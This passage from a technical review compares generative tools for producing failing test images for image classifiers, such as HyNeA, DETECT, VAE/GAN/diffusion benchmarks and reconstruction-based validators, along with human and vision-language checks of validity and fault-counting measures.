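5. HyNeA calculates a loss and uses its gradient to adjust the added network. The diffusion model and the model under test stay fixed.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

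For a classifier, the loss is

$$L = \|x - x_0\| - \ln \sigma_t(x)$$

where $x_0$ is the first image, $x$ is the current one and $\sigma_t(x)$ is the confidence in the target class. If that confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the second term falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The first term discourages large pixel changes, but it doesn't check that the label still holds.

The gradient has to pass back through the model under test and every refinement step, so HyNeA needs white-box access and a lot of memory, but it takes few attempts. Weissl and colleagues compared it with Mimicry and with the latent search that Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues released as *GIFTbench*. The table shows the ImageNet results, with ranges across three classifiers.

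| Method | Predictions changed | Seconds per test | Classifier runs per test | Original class still present | Realism, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 64–98 | 17–25 | 79% | 0.75 |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 109–121 | 2,485–2,529 | 29% | 0.39 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 190–213 | 282–700 | 46% | 0.44 |

HyNeA ran the classifier about a hundredth as often as Mimicry, but each attempt took much longer, so the total times were closer than the number of runs would suggest. Mimicry also had to use HyNeA's loss instead of its own scores, which may have disadvantaged it.

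The last two columns come from paid annotators, who each saw one of two sets of images, rated the realism of each image from 1 to 5 and said whether the original class was present. Each set contained ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, one of a pizza and one of a teddy bear. Eleven people gave valid responses for one set and nine for the other. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, but it is based on only 20 images from each tool, and GIFTbench's scores are based on only four. The annotators' agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

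HyNeA changed the classifier's answer on every face, compared with 47% for GIFTbench and 1% for Mimicry. In road scenes, HyNeA changed all of the detector's top five detections, compared with 72% on average for GIFTbench. But nobody rated the face and driving images, and some of the changed outputs may be correct. If HyNeA removes a person's glasses and the classifier then reports no glasses, the classifier is right. Similarly, a changed detection may be correct if the edit erased the object.

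For the faces and road scenes, Weissl and colleagues chose the learning rate using FID, a score that compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. The learning rate controls how much HyNeA adjusts the added network at each attempt. Very low rates took up to 20 minutes per test with little gain in quality, while high rates visibly damaged the images. On ImageNet, FID and human ratings of realism had a correlation of 0.82 across these settings. FID can therefore help a tester choose a setting, but it can't confirm that a particular image has kept its label.

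### Changing one feature at a time

HyNeA can make a classifier fail, but its images don't directly show which feature caused the failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that changes features one at a time. It uses StyleGAN instead of a diffusion model because StyleGAN has thousands of internal channels, many of which each mainly control one feature, such as eyebrow height or lighting.

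To test a classifier that detects glasses, DETECT first generates a face. It uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's raw score for glasses, then changes each one by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower confidence. A channel counts as influential if changing it lowers the score by more than 40%.

A vision-language model then compares the two faces, using a mask that shows where they differ, and checks whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. If they haven't, DETECT labels the feature spurious, meaning that the classifier relies on something irrelevant to the task. For example, if changing only the eyebrows lowers the score from 5.0 to 2.8, DETECT flags the eyebrows because of the 44% drop, even though the classifier still correctly reports glasses. A spurious feature is therefore a possible weakness and doesn't always cause a wrong answer.

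If the glasses do change, DETECT looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The vision-language model then relabels the new image, since the original label may no longer apply.

Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that detected glasses with almost equal accuracy, a ResNet-50 (99.70%) and SWAG, a vision transformer (99.17%). Of the influential changes they analysed, 329 of 415 for ResNet-50 (79%) altered the glasses themselves, compared with only 55 of 168 for SWAG (33%). SWAG often responded to face width, lighting and exposure, while ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing. A YOLO car detector responded to colour saturation and contrast.

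SWAG's result was unexpected because earlier work had reported that it was robust to spurious features. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping its main layers fixed while it was being trained to classify faces may have prevented it from adapting to the task.

They also report the share of influential channels that were relevant, 0.65 for ResNet-50 and 0.41 for SWAG. These figures are less reliable because the relevant and spurious groups overlap. For SWAG, they count 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels out of only 60. The generator's features aren't perfectly separate either, and poor lighting can make glasses harder to see, so a drop in confidence may sometimes be reasonable.

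Chen and colleagues assessed the quality of DETECT's images with automatic measures of similarity to the starting image, and no one rated how realistic the images looked. Sixty-nine people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered 1,069 questions about changes and labels, which the researchers used to check the vision-language models' judgements. For glasses, a simpler version of DETECT scored 0.73 on structural similarity and took 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 0.42 and 97 seconds for Mimicry. Mimicry got closer to the decision boundary on cars.

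Chen and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50's final layer on a mixture of ordinary and generated faces. Accuracy on new boundary images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 99.7%. The same generator produced the boundary images and the generated training images, and the same vision-language model labeled both, so the improvement may not carry over to difficult real faces.

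### Three generators on five tasks

Maryam and colleagues' benchmark compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model using the same search. The five tasks were MNIST digits, photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet photographs of teddy bears and of pizzas. The classifiers' reported accuracies were 99.46% on MNIST, 95.20% on SVHN, 86.38% on CIFAR-10 and 75.00% on ImageNet.

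Each generator produced 100 seeds per task, and the search used only those the classifier labelled as expected. It ran for up to 250 iterations per seed, with a population of 25 images.

For the benchmark, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people through Mechanical Turk, two for each of 182 surveys. For each failure, each person chose the class they saw or said that the image didn't belong to the domain. An image counted as valid only if both people considered it valid. Maryam and colleagues say they excluded disagreements, but their percentages still use all failures as the denominator, so a disputed image lowers the valid share as much as an invalid one.

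Every column of the table is for the larger step size except the last, which is for the smaller one, a tenth as large.

| Task | Generator | Usable seeds | Failures | Valid failures | True misclassifications | True misclassifications, smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 2 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 5 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 6 |
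| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 29 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 39 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
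| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 | 36 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 65 |

At the larger step, nearly every search ended in a failure, so failure counts barely differ between generators. Only 363 of the 1,104 failures (33%) were true misclassifications. For the diffusion model, true misclassifications made up 12 of 87 failures on MNIST, 37 of 87 on CIFAR-10 and 63 of 73 on pizzas.

Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on colour photographs, which probably explains why it did better on those than on small grey digits. On CIFAR-10, it produced 37 true misclassifications, about seven times the GAN's 5. The paper's text includes the figure "up to 32×", but its table doesn't support that.

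The VAE had the opposite problem. It did well on digits but could use only 14 of its 100 teddy bear seeds, probably because its blurred reconstructions were already hard to recognise. For those 14, the search needed an average of only 1.36 iterations to make the classifier fail. Nine of the 14 failures were true misclassifications, which is a poor yield from 100 seeds.

The ImageNet figures may overstate validity because assessors could choose "another real-world object", so a pizza that turned into a plate could still count as valid. The true misclassifications avoid this problem because they include only images that still show the original class. None of the generators did well on house numbers, where neighbouring digits often appear in the picture.

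Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels across the generators. The total number of true misclassifications rose from 271 with the smaller step to 363 with the larger one. But for diffusion on SVHN, true misclassifications fell from 15 to 4, even though failures rose from 66 to 95. A tester should therefore have people check a small sample at each step size before starting a large run.

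### The cost of a useful test

The diffusion model needed fewer iterations than the others on the first three datasets, but each of its images took much longer to generate. Without batching, which means generating several images at once, the generation time for one search is roughly

$$\text{iterations} \times 25 \times \text{time per image}$$

For digits from the diffusion model, this time is 26.77 × 25 × 0.961 ≈ 643 seconds. For the VAE, it is 62.92 × 25 × 0.00027 ≈ 0.4 seconds. The table gives this time for every task at the larger step, along with the average number of failures people would have to check to find one true misclassification.

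| Task | VAE, seconds | GAN, seconds | Diffusion, seconds | VAE, checks | GAN, checks | Diffusion, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.9 | 643 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| SVHN | 2.7 | 1.7 | 401 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 675 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| Teddy bear | 0.4 | 13.6 | 323 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Pizza | 0.8 | 24.8 | 610 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

On MNIST, the diffusion model takes about 78 minutes of computing per true misclassification, compared with just over a second for the VAE. The VAE also leaves fewer failures for people to check, so it is the better choice there. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model takes about 26 minutes and the GAN about 15 seconds, but people have to check nearly six times as many failures with the GAN.

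A well-optimised system would probably take less time than this, because a graphics card can process images in batches. In Weissl and colleagues' comparison, GIFTbench's diffusion search on ImageNet took about 0.3 to 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.9 seconds in the benchmark. That would make diffusion roughly three to seven times faster, but still much slower than a VAE or a small GAN.

The best choice also depends on what people's time costs. Suppose a graphics card costs \$0.50 an hour, assessors earn \$15 an hour, and two of them spend ten seconds each on every failure. With the unbatched times, a true misclassification costs about:

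| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | \$0.23 | \$0.19 | \$1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | \$0.81 | \$1.15 | \$0.42 |

At these invented prices, diffusion is the cheapest option on CIFAR-10 despite its computing time, because it produces so few bad images for people to reject. On MNIST, it is by far the most expensive.

The generators also need one-off training. For digits, this took 6 minutes for the VAE, 9 for the GAN and 405 for the diffusion model, which had already been trained on other images. For ImageNet, the reported time was 15 days for the GAN and 30 minutes for the diffusion model. The 30 minutes covered only fine-tuning, which Maryam and colleagues did separately for teddy bears and pizzas, so testing all 1,000 classes this way would take much longer.

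The benchmark tests particular models, so its results don't apply to every GAN or VAE. Its CIFAR-10 GAN was fairly simple, and only 5 of its 69 failures were true misclassifications. Merabishvili and colleagues used the more advanced StyleGAN2 on the same dataset, and people accepted 13 of 25 failures even without truncation. They tested a different classifier and screened out images that had changed too much, so the generator may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who lacks the resources for diffusion should try a stronger GAN before ruling GANs out for photographs.

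## Checking validity, labels and realism

A search can't distinguish a weakness in the model from a mistake by the generator, so generator mistakes that are rare among all the generated images can be common among the failures it finds.

As with mislabelled synthetic pictures, the problem grows as the model improves. If a share $i$ of all images no longer match their labels, and the tester counts a share $f$ of all images as failures, then mismatched images make up at most $i/f$ of the failures.

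In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked both a random sample and a sample of failures. Their tool, like LANCE, edits a photograph's caption and redraws the photograph to match, using a diffusion model that follows the original outlines. Among 300 randomly chosen redrawn ImageNet pictures, people found one that no longer matched its label. Among 100 pictures that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, they accepted only 82.7%.

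Selection can't explain the whole gap. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the pictures, so if 0.3% of all pictures no longer matched their labels, those pictures could make up at most 0.6% of the failures. People may have answered a different question about each sample. In any case, a tester who had checked only the random sample would have expected almost none of the failures to come from mislabeled pictures.

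The same tool altered simulated street scenes. Raters reached a consensus on 13 of the altered pictures, and the pedestrians were still visible in 11 of those. A network that labels each pixel made 34% more errors on pedestrians in the altered scenes than in the originals. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because the pedestrians were no longer in the picture.

### Better models, worse failures

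A search usually keeps altering an image until the model fails or the budget runs out. The more robust the model is, the more the search has to alter the image, and the more likely it is that the original label will no longer be correct.

Riccio and Tonella's DeepJanus experiments on a good and a poor digit classifier support this. People misread 23% of the images that the good classifier misclassified and 9% of those that the poor one did. Even when they read the digit correctly, they were less sure about the good classifier's images, with an average confidence of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier's.

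Other raters saw pairs of failing images, one from the weaker classifier and one from the better one, and chose the image that was easier to read. Both raters of a pair chose the weaker classifier's image in 77 of 100 pairs and the better one's in 4, and they disagreed on the rest. For pairs of roads, both chose the weaker driving network's road as easier to drive in 79 cases and the better network's in 9. These totals apparently include ten attention checks with obvious answers.

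The study covers only two versions of each model, and only one person read each digit, so a careless reading could cause a valid image to be counted as invalid. But the results are consistent, so a tester who measured the share of valid failures on an old model should measure it again after improving the model.

### Reconstruction error

Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE trained on the same images as the model under test usually reconstructs images well if they are similar to its training data and badly if they are not.

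Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used this for a validator that later work calls DAIV. Its decoder returns an expected value $\mu_p$ and a spread $\sigma_p$ for each pixel $p$. If the values follow a bell curve, the score of an image $x$ is, apart from a constant,

$$R(x) = -\sum_p \left[\frac{(x_p - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} + \ln \sigma_p\right]$$

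A higher score means the image looks more like the training data. Suppose the decoder predicts that a background pixel is black, with a spread of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of 0.1 on that pixel lowers the score by 2, and the same noise on 500 such pixels lowers it by 1,000, although a person could still read the digit easily.

To set the threshold, the tester needs an anomaly set, a collection of images that certainly don't belong. For handwritten digits, this can be a set of clothing pictures. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

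$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is here the share of accepted images that are digits and $R$ is the share of digits that the validator accepts. With 1,000 digits and 1,000 pictures of clothing, a threshold that lets through 950 digits and 100 shirts scores 0.93. A stricter one that lets through 900 digits and 20 shirts scores 0.94, so the tester would choose it. The resulting threshold is good at separating digits from shirts, but the tester needs to separate readable digits from ruined ones.

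SelfOracle, which Stocco and others developed for driving systems, needs no anomaly set. Riccio and Tonella describe how it fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester picks a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and sets the threshold $\theta$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{error} > \theta) = \alpha$$

for ordinary images. In the simplest Gamma distribution, with a shape of 1 and an average error of 10, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of 46, and a rate of 0.01% gives 92. The rate controls how many good images the validator rejects. It doesn't show how many bad ones get through.

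Dola and colleagues applied their validator to tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. It rejected 42% of the tests on average and all of them in the worst case. They then added the VAE's score to the search objective to make the search produce only valid images. But if the same VAE guides the search and checks the results, a high pass rate is weak evidence that people would accept the images.

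Neither validator checks the label. If a search turns a 5 into a neat 6, the VAE can rebuild the 6 accurately because its training data included many 6s.

### Distance from the seed

Other checks compare the altered image with its seed. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images in terms of brightness, contrast and pattern. For a small patch $x$ of one image and the matching patch $y$ of the other, it is

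$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are average brightnesses, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. If a patch gets brighter overall, from an average of 0.5 to 0.8, and nothing else changes, it scores about 0.90.

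LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Merabishvili and colleagues used, runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations at several layers. Its developers fitted the weights of the comparison to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. DINOv2 distance, used to measure drift in the LATTE experiments, compares one overall vector per image, so it is less sensitive to the exact position of each pixel.

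These distances don't measure realism, since a 9 in someone else's handwriting may be far from its seed and still look completely natural. A short distance also doesn't guarantee that the seed's label is still correct.

How well such measures match human judgement depends heavily on the data. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) compared 13 of them with human labels on two datasets. One came from a company that inspects power lines and had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to its photographs. The other contained CIFAR-10 pictures altered by changing the brightness or contrast, or by adding frost or JPEG compression. In the CIFAR-10 dataset, an altered picture counted as valid if people gave it the same label, "car" or "not car", as the original. The table shows how five measures correlated with validity.

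| Measure | Power lines | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a network's features | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Visual information fidelity | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Difference in a network's activations | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.02 | −0.09 |

LPIPS and DINOv2 distance weren't among the 13, but the first and third measures work in similar ways. Feature similarity was the best guide on power lines but useless on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction error was almost useless on both datasets. Ghobari and colleagues attribute its poor result on power lines to reusing a VAE design from earlier work without adapting it.

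Their own tool, HiL-TV, combines all 13 measures. People first label part of the data, and a simple classifier trained on these labels predicts validity. HiL-TV keeps predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, sends some of the remaining pairs to a person to label, and retrains the classifier on the answers. On the power-line images, it reached 96% accuracy after people had labelled 19.5% of the data. On CIFAR-10, people had to label 48.8% of the data for it to reach 96% accuracy, and 82.1% for it to reach 99%.

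These accuracies count every human-labelled image as correct, because the experiment took the "human" answers from the known labels. At 99% overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, the tool labelled only 17.9% of the images itself and got about 1 in 18 of those wrong. That is still useful, but the 1% error rate is for all the images, including those labelled by humans.

### Five generators, two validators and 220 people

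Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared automatic validators with people on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and the feature perturbations of Dunn and colleagues. Each tool produced 100 failing images of the digit 5 from MNIST and 100 from photographed house numbers (SVHN). All except DeepJanus also produced 20 of pizzas from ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test one classifier instead of comparing several.

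They recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk, and two of them classified each image. The last column of the table gives the share of valid images that kept their label. This share and the share of images that people accepted both exclude images on which the two raters disagreed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Images | Tool | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Raters agreed | Kept label |
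|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 93 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 68 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 73 | 50 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 74 | 9 |
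| SVHN | Feature perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 75 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 76 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. But people accepted 819 (90%) of the 914 images on which the two raters agreed, so a validator that accepted every image would have matched them 90% of the time. On the same images, DAIV matched them 70% of the time and SelfOracle 81%.

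The validators were especially poor at catching bad images. People rejected 95 images, 30 of them house numbers from DeepJanus. Of the other 65, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle rejected none.

The validators made both kinds of error on DeepXplore's digits. People accepted 75 of the digits, but DAIV rejected 65 of these. People rejected 18 others, but both validators accepted them all. DeepXplore's lighting changes had turned some images almost completely white or black, and a nearly blank image may be easy for a VAE to rebuild.

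The raters agreed on 99 of DLFuzz's digit images and accepted all of them, but DAIV rejected 59. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint noise there makes an image unusual without making it harder to read. This casts doubt on Dola and colleagues' figure of 42% invalid tests, at least as an estimate of how many tests people would find unreadable. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on images with faint noise.

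DeepJanus's house-number images mostly failed automated validation for a similar reason. The tool draws them in black and white, while the training data are colour photographs. DAIV accepted none of them and SelfOracle accepted 1%, but people could still see a digit in 61%.

SINVAD's images of house numbers had the opposite problem. Both validators accepted all of them and people accepted 90%, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. The search had mostly produced convincing images of other digits. The classifier may have labelled many of them correctly, which checking reconstruction error would not have revealed.

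On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. The VAEs had learned so many textures and edges from the varied photographs that they could rebuild almost anything, including SINVAD images that people described as showing no real object. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity photographs didn't help because faces share many of these textures and edges.

After both human checks, roughly 540 of the 1,080 images, or half, remain as true misclassifications. That share is higher than the one third in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, but the two studies used different tools and settings.

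The study tested only one class per dataset, so it can't show whether the digit 1 or a photograph of a dog would give similar results. The ImageNet figures are especially uncertain because people agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 pizza images, so its 60% validity means six valid images out of ten. Discarding disagreements also favours the generators, because two raters are most likely to disagree on ambiguous images. If disputed images counted as rejections, SINVAD's validity on house numbers would fall from 90% to 67%.

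The generators may not have caused all of the label losses. Only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images kept their label, although the tool makes changes that are almost invisible. Many of the original photographs may already have been hard to read, since they are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits.

### Designing a human check

Such a problem is easier to spot if the survey also includes unaltered seeds. If people misread 15% of the failing images and 10% of the seeds, the generator probably caused only a small part of the misreadings. Generated images that the model classified correctly are another useful control, because they show how much worse the failures are than the generator's ordinary output.

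The wording of the question also matters, because "Is this still a 5?" suggests an answer. Riccio and Tonella let people choose any of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit", which tested validity and the label at once. Listing all 1,000 ImageNet classes was impractical, so for those images they offered the expected class, the classifier's prediction, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

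People who label pictures need enough time to look at them. The CIFAR-10 labels that Ghobari and colleagues used came from an earlier survey that allowed at most 200 milliseconds per picture. A picture that people misread in that time may be clear to someone who looks for five seconds.

Some labels require an expert. Two raters checked the power-line photographs after about three hours of training, using written criteria for distortion, missing parts and invented objects. Their agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. They couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked after the diffusion model had added snow, so the company's experts checked every image the raters had passed. The two raters also had to see the original photograph, whereas in a digit survey, showing the seed could encourage people to read the old label into an ambiguous shape.

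The rule for combining answers can change the result as much as the images do. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of recognising a particular smudged 5:

| Rule | Chance of accepting the image |
|---|---|
| Both of two raters | 49% |
| At least four of five | 53% |
| At least two of three | 78% |

A paper should report its rule for accepting images and count accepted, rejected and disputed images separately. It also needs enough images to estimate the acceptance rate precisely. If people accept 80 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 3 points takes almost 700 images.

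Raters need to be asked about realism separately. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic for simulated cars, describes a survey in which 30 experienced drivers watched 12 videos. They rated the paths of the surrounding vehicles on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic", and had to give a reason for any rating below neutral. These reasons can show whether a car moved in a physically impossible way or was only driven badly. The question covered only the vehicles' paths, so a high rating doesn't show that the rest of the scene was realistic.

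A more direct test is to recreate the rendered scene in the real world. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports such a test for a system that answers questions about what is happening inside a car. The researchers recreated and photographed 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll for a baby, and three people confirmed that each photograph matched its rendering. The system's results on the photographs and the renderings agreed 89% of the time.

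The sample mixed passing and failing tests, so that figure doesn't show how many failures were real. The results differed for about six scenes. If the sample contained 12 failures, and all six differences were failures that disappeared in the real car, the rendering would have caused half the failures.

### Vision-language models as judges

Using a vision-language model to check thousands of images costs much less than paying people to do it. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used two such models to assess realism. The instructions were to act as a driving expert, examine road markings, lighting and shadows, and ignore compression damage. Each model's output had to include a description of the scene, up to three cues for or against its realism, a judgment of whether a driver could plausibly encounter it, and a confidence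 rating from 1 to 5.

The evidence that such answers match people's is mixed. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that vision-language judges agreed with people about 70% of the time on three tasks involving driving scenes. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 66.5% of judgements about whether generated images were correct. Across all types of output, agreement was 70.8%, but chance alone would give about 50%. Scott's pi removes the chance part:

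$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \approx \frac{0.708 - 0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.42$$

The published value is 0.41.

*GENIUS* (2026) reports much better results. Five experts rated 100 images from two generators, Nano Banana Pro and Bagel, and their scores correlated strongly with those of the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. But if one generator was much better than the other, that difference could account for most of the correlation. A second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave systematically lower scores, so a threshold chosen for one judge may not suit another.

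A judge's confidence and reasons may also be unreliable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on real and generated faces. In June 2026, the best were about as accurate as people in their twenties and thirties, and newer models soon surpassed people in that age group. But some models strongly favoured one answer, and their confidence was mostly unrelated to whether they were right. The cues they listed matched their verdicts more closely than the correct answers, so a plausible explanation from a model isn't evidence that its verdict is correct.

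These comparisons didn't use images that a search had selected because they made a classifier fail. A judge may do worse on those, especially if it shares weaknesses with the classifier. Even a judge with 70% accuracy can only help choose which images people check first; it can't replace their checks. Suppose 333 of 1,000 reported failures are true misclassifications, about the share in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, and the judge is right about 70% of the true failures and 70% of the false ones. It accepts 233 true failures and 200 false ones, which raises the share of true failures from 33% to 54%, but it also discards 100 true failures.

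### Do unrealistic failures matter?

Dola and colleagues argue that invalid tests cost money to run but show little about how the model handles its real task. Developers also have to sort through the failures, and may give up on a tool that mostly shows them unrecognizable images. Invalid tests can also inflate neuron coverage, in one example from 69% to 81%. Riccio and Tonella similarly argue that fixing failures on valid but very unlikely inputs may not make the system more reliable in use.

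How much these objections matter depends on who chooses the inputs. An attacker has no reason to choose natural ones, so for security testing it matters whether someone could get the altered image into the system. DLFuzz's noisy digits, for example, don't look like anything a scanner would normally produce, but 99% of the valid ones kept their label, so nearly all of those are real errors that an attacker with access to the pixels could exploit.

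Unrealistic failures could also matter in ordinary use if they reveal that the model relies on brittle features, which are patterns that have little to do with the task. If a few odd pixels in an empty corner make a classifier read a 9 as a 4, the classifier is giving weight to a part of the image that should be irrelevant. It might also misclassify ordinary images with a smudge in that corner.

That is possible, but the evidence doesn't support assuming it. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to adversarial attacks was almost unrelated to robustness on newly collected photographs. In Attaoui and colleagues' Mars experiment, the generated images with the lowest scores were the least useful for retraining. A developer who suspects a brittle feature should look for real images that contain it and check whether the model fails more often on those images.

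An image with no recognisable content can't count as a misclassification in either kind of testing, but it can still test whether the system rejects bad input. If a bank adds an input check to its cheque reader, illegible smears can test that check. The test passes if the reader refuses to return a digit.

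## From failing inputs to distinct faults

One fault can cause thousands of failures, so even a large set of human-confirmed failures may show a single weakness. If a classifier misreads 9s with thin strokes, a tool that finds one such image can probably make hundreds more failures by shifting it a pixel or changing a few grey levels, but each further failure of the same kind is less useful. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* that every input has many close neighbours, so many similar errors lie near any one error.

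The term "fault detection" can hide the difference between failing inputs and distinct faults. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, uses it for the task of finding inputs that a model gets wrong. A paper that reports 1,000 detected faults may therefore have found 1,000 failing images with far fewer causes.

### Six measures

Studies of test generators use six main measures:

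- The failure count is the number of generated tests on which the model fails. It usually rises the longer a tool runs.
- The share of failing tests is the failure count divided by the number of tests generated.
- The share of failing seeds is the percentage of seeds from which the tool produced at least one failure.
- The number of distinct wrong classes is how many different incorrect labels the model gives.
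- The number of clusters is how many groups of similar failures there are, on the assumption that each group has its own cause.
- The mutation score is the share of deliberately damaged models that a test set detects.

In this invented example, two tools start from the same ten images of a 9. Tool A makes one test from each seed, and tool B makes 50.

| Measure | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 10 | 500 |
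| Failures | 6 | 40 |
| Share of failing tests | 60% | 8% |
| Share of failing seeds | 60% | 90% |
| Distinct wrong classes | 4 | 1 |

Tool B does better on failures and seeds, and tool A does better on the other two measures. B's lead on seeds is due in large part to its 50 attempts at each seed.

All of B's failures are 9s that the classifier labelled "4", so they may share a cause. But a classifier could confuse 9s with 4s for several reasons, such as thin strokes or an open loop, so the number of wrong classes is only a rough guide to the number of faults.

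### Four tools on three datasets

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four tools in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*. DeepHunter and SINVAD are the coverage-guided fuzzer and the latent-space search described earlier. *DeepFault* (2019) introduced the third tool, which looks for neurons whose activity is linked to wrong answers and changes images to activate those neurons. The fourth, AdvGAN, trains a network to alter an image in a single step so that the classifier fails.

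The classifiers were LeNet-5 for MNIST digits, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each classifier, Mzoughi and colleagues took ten separate groups of 100 test images that it had classified correctly, and ran the tools on each group with default settings. DeepHunter's results are averages over six coverage criteria, and DeepFault's over three ways of scoring neurons.

| Dataset | Tool | Failing seeds | Failing tests | LPIPS | Average change | Spread of change | Seconds per image |
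|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.178 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 | 46.34 |
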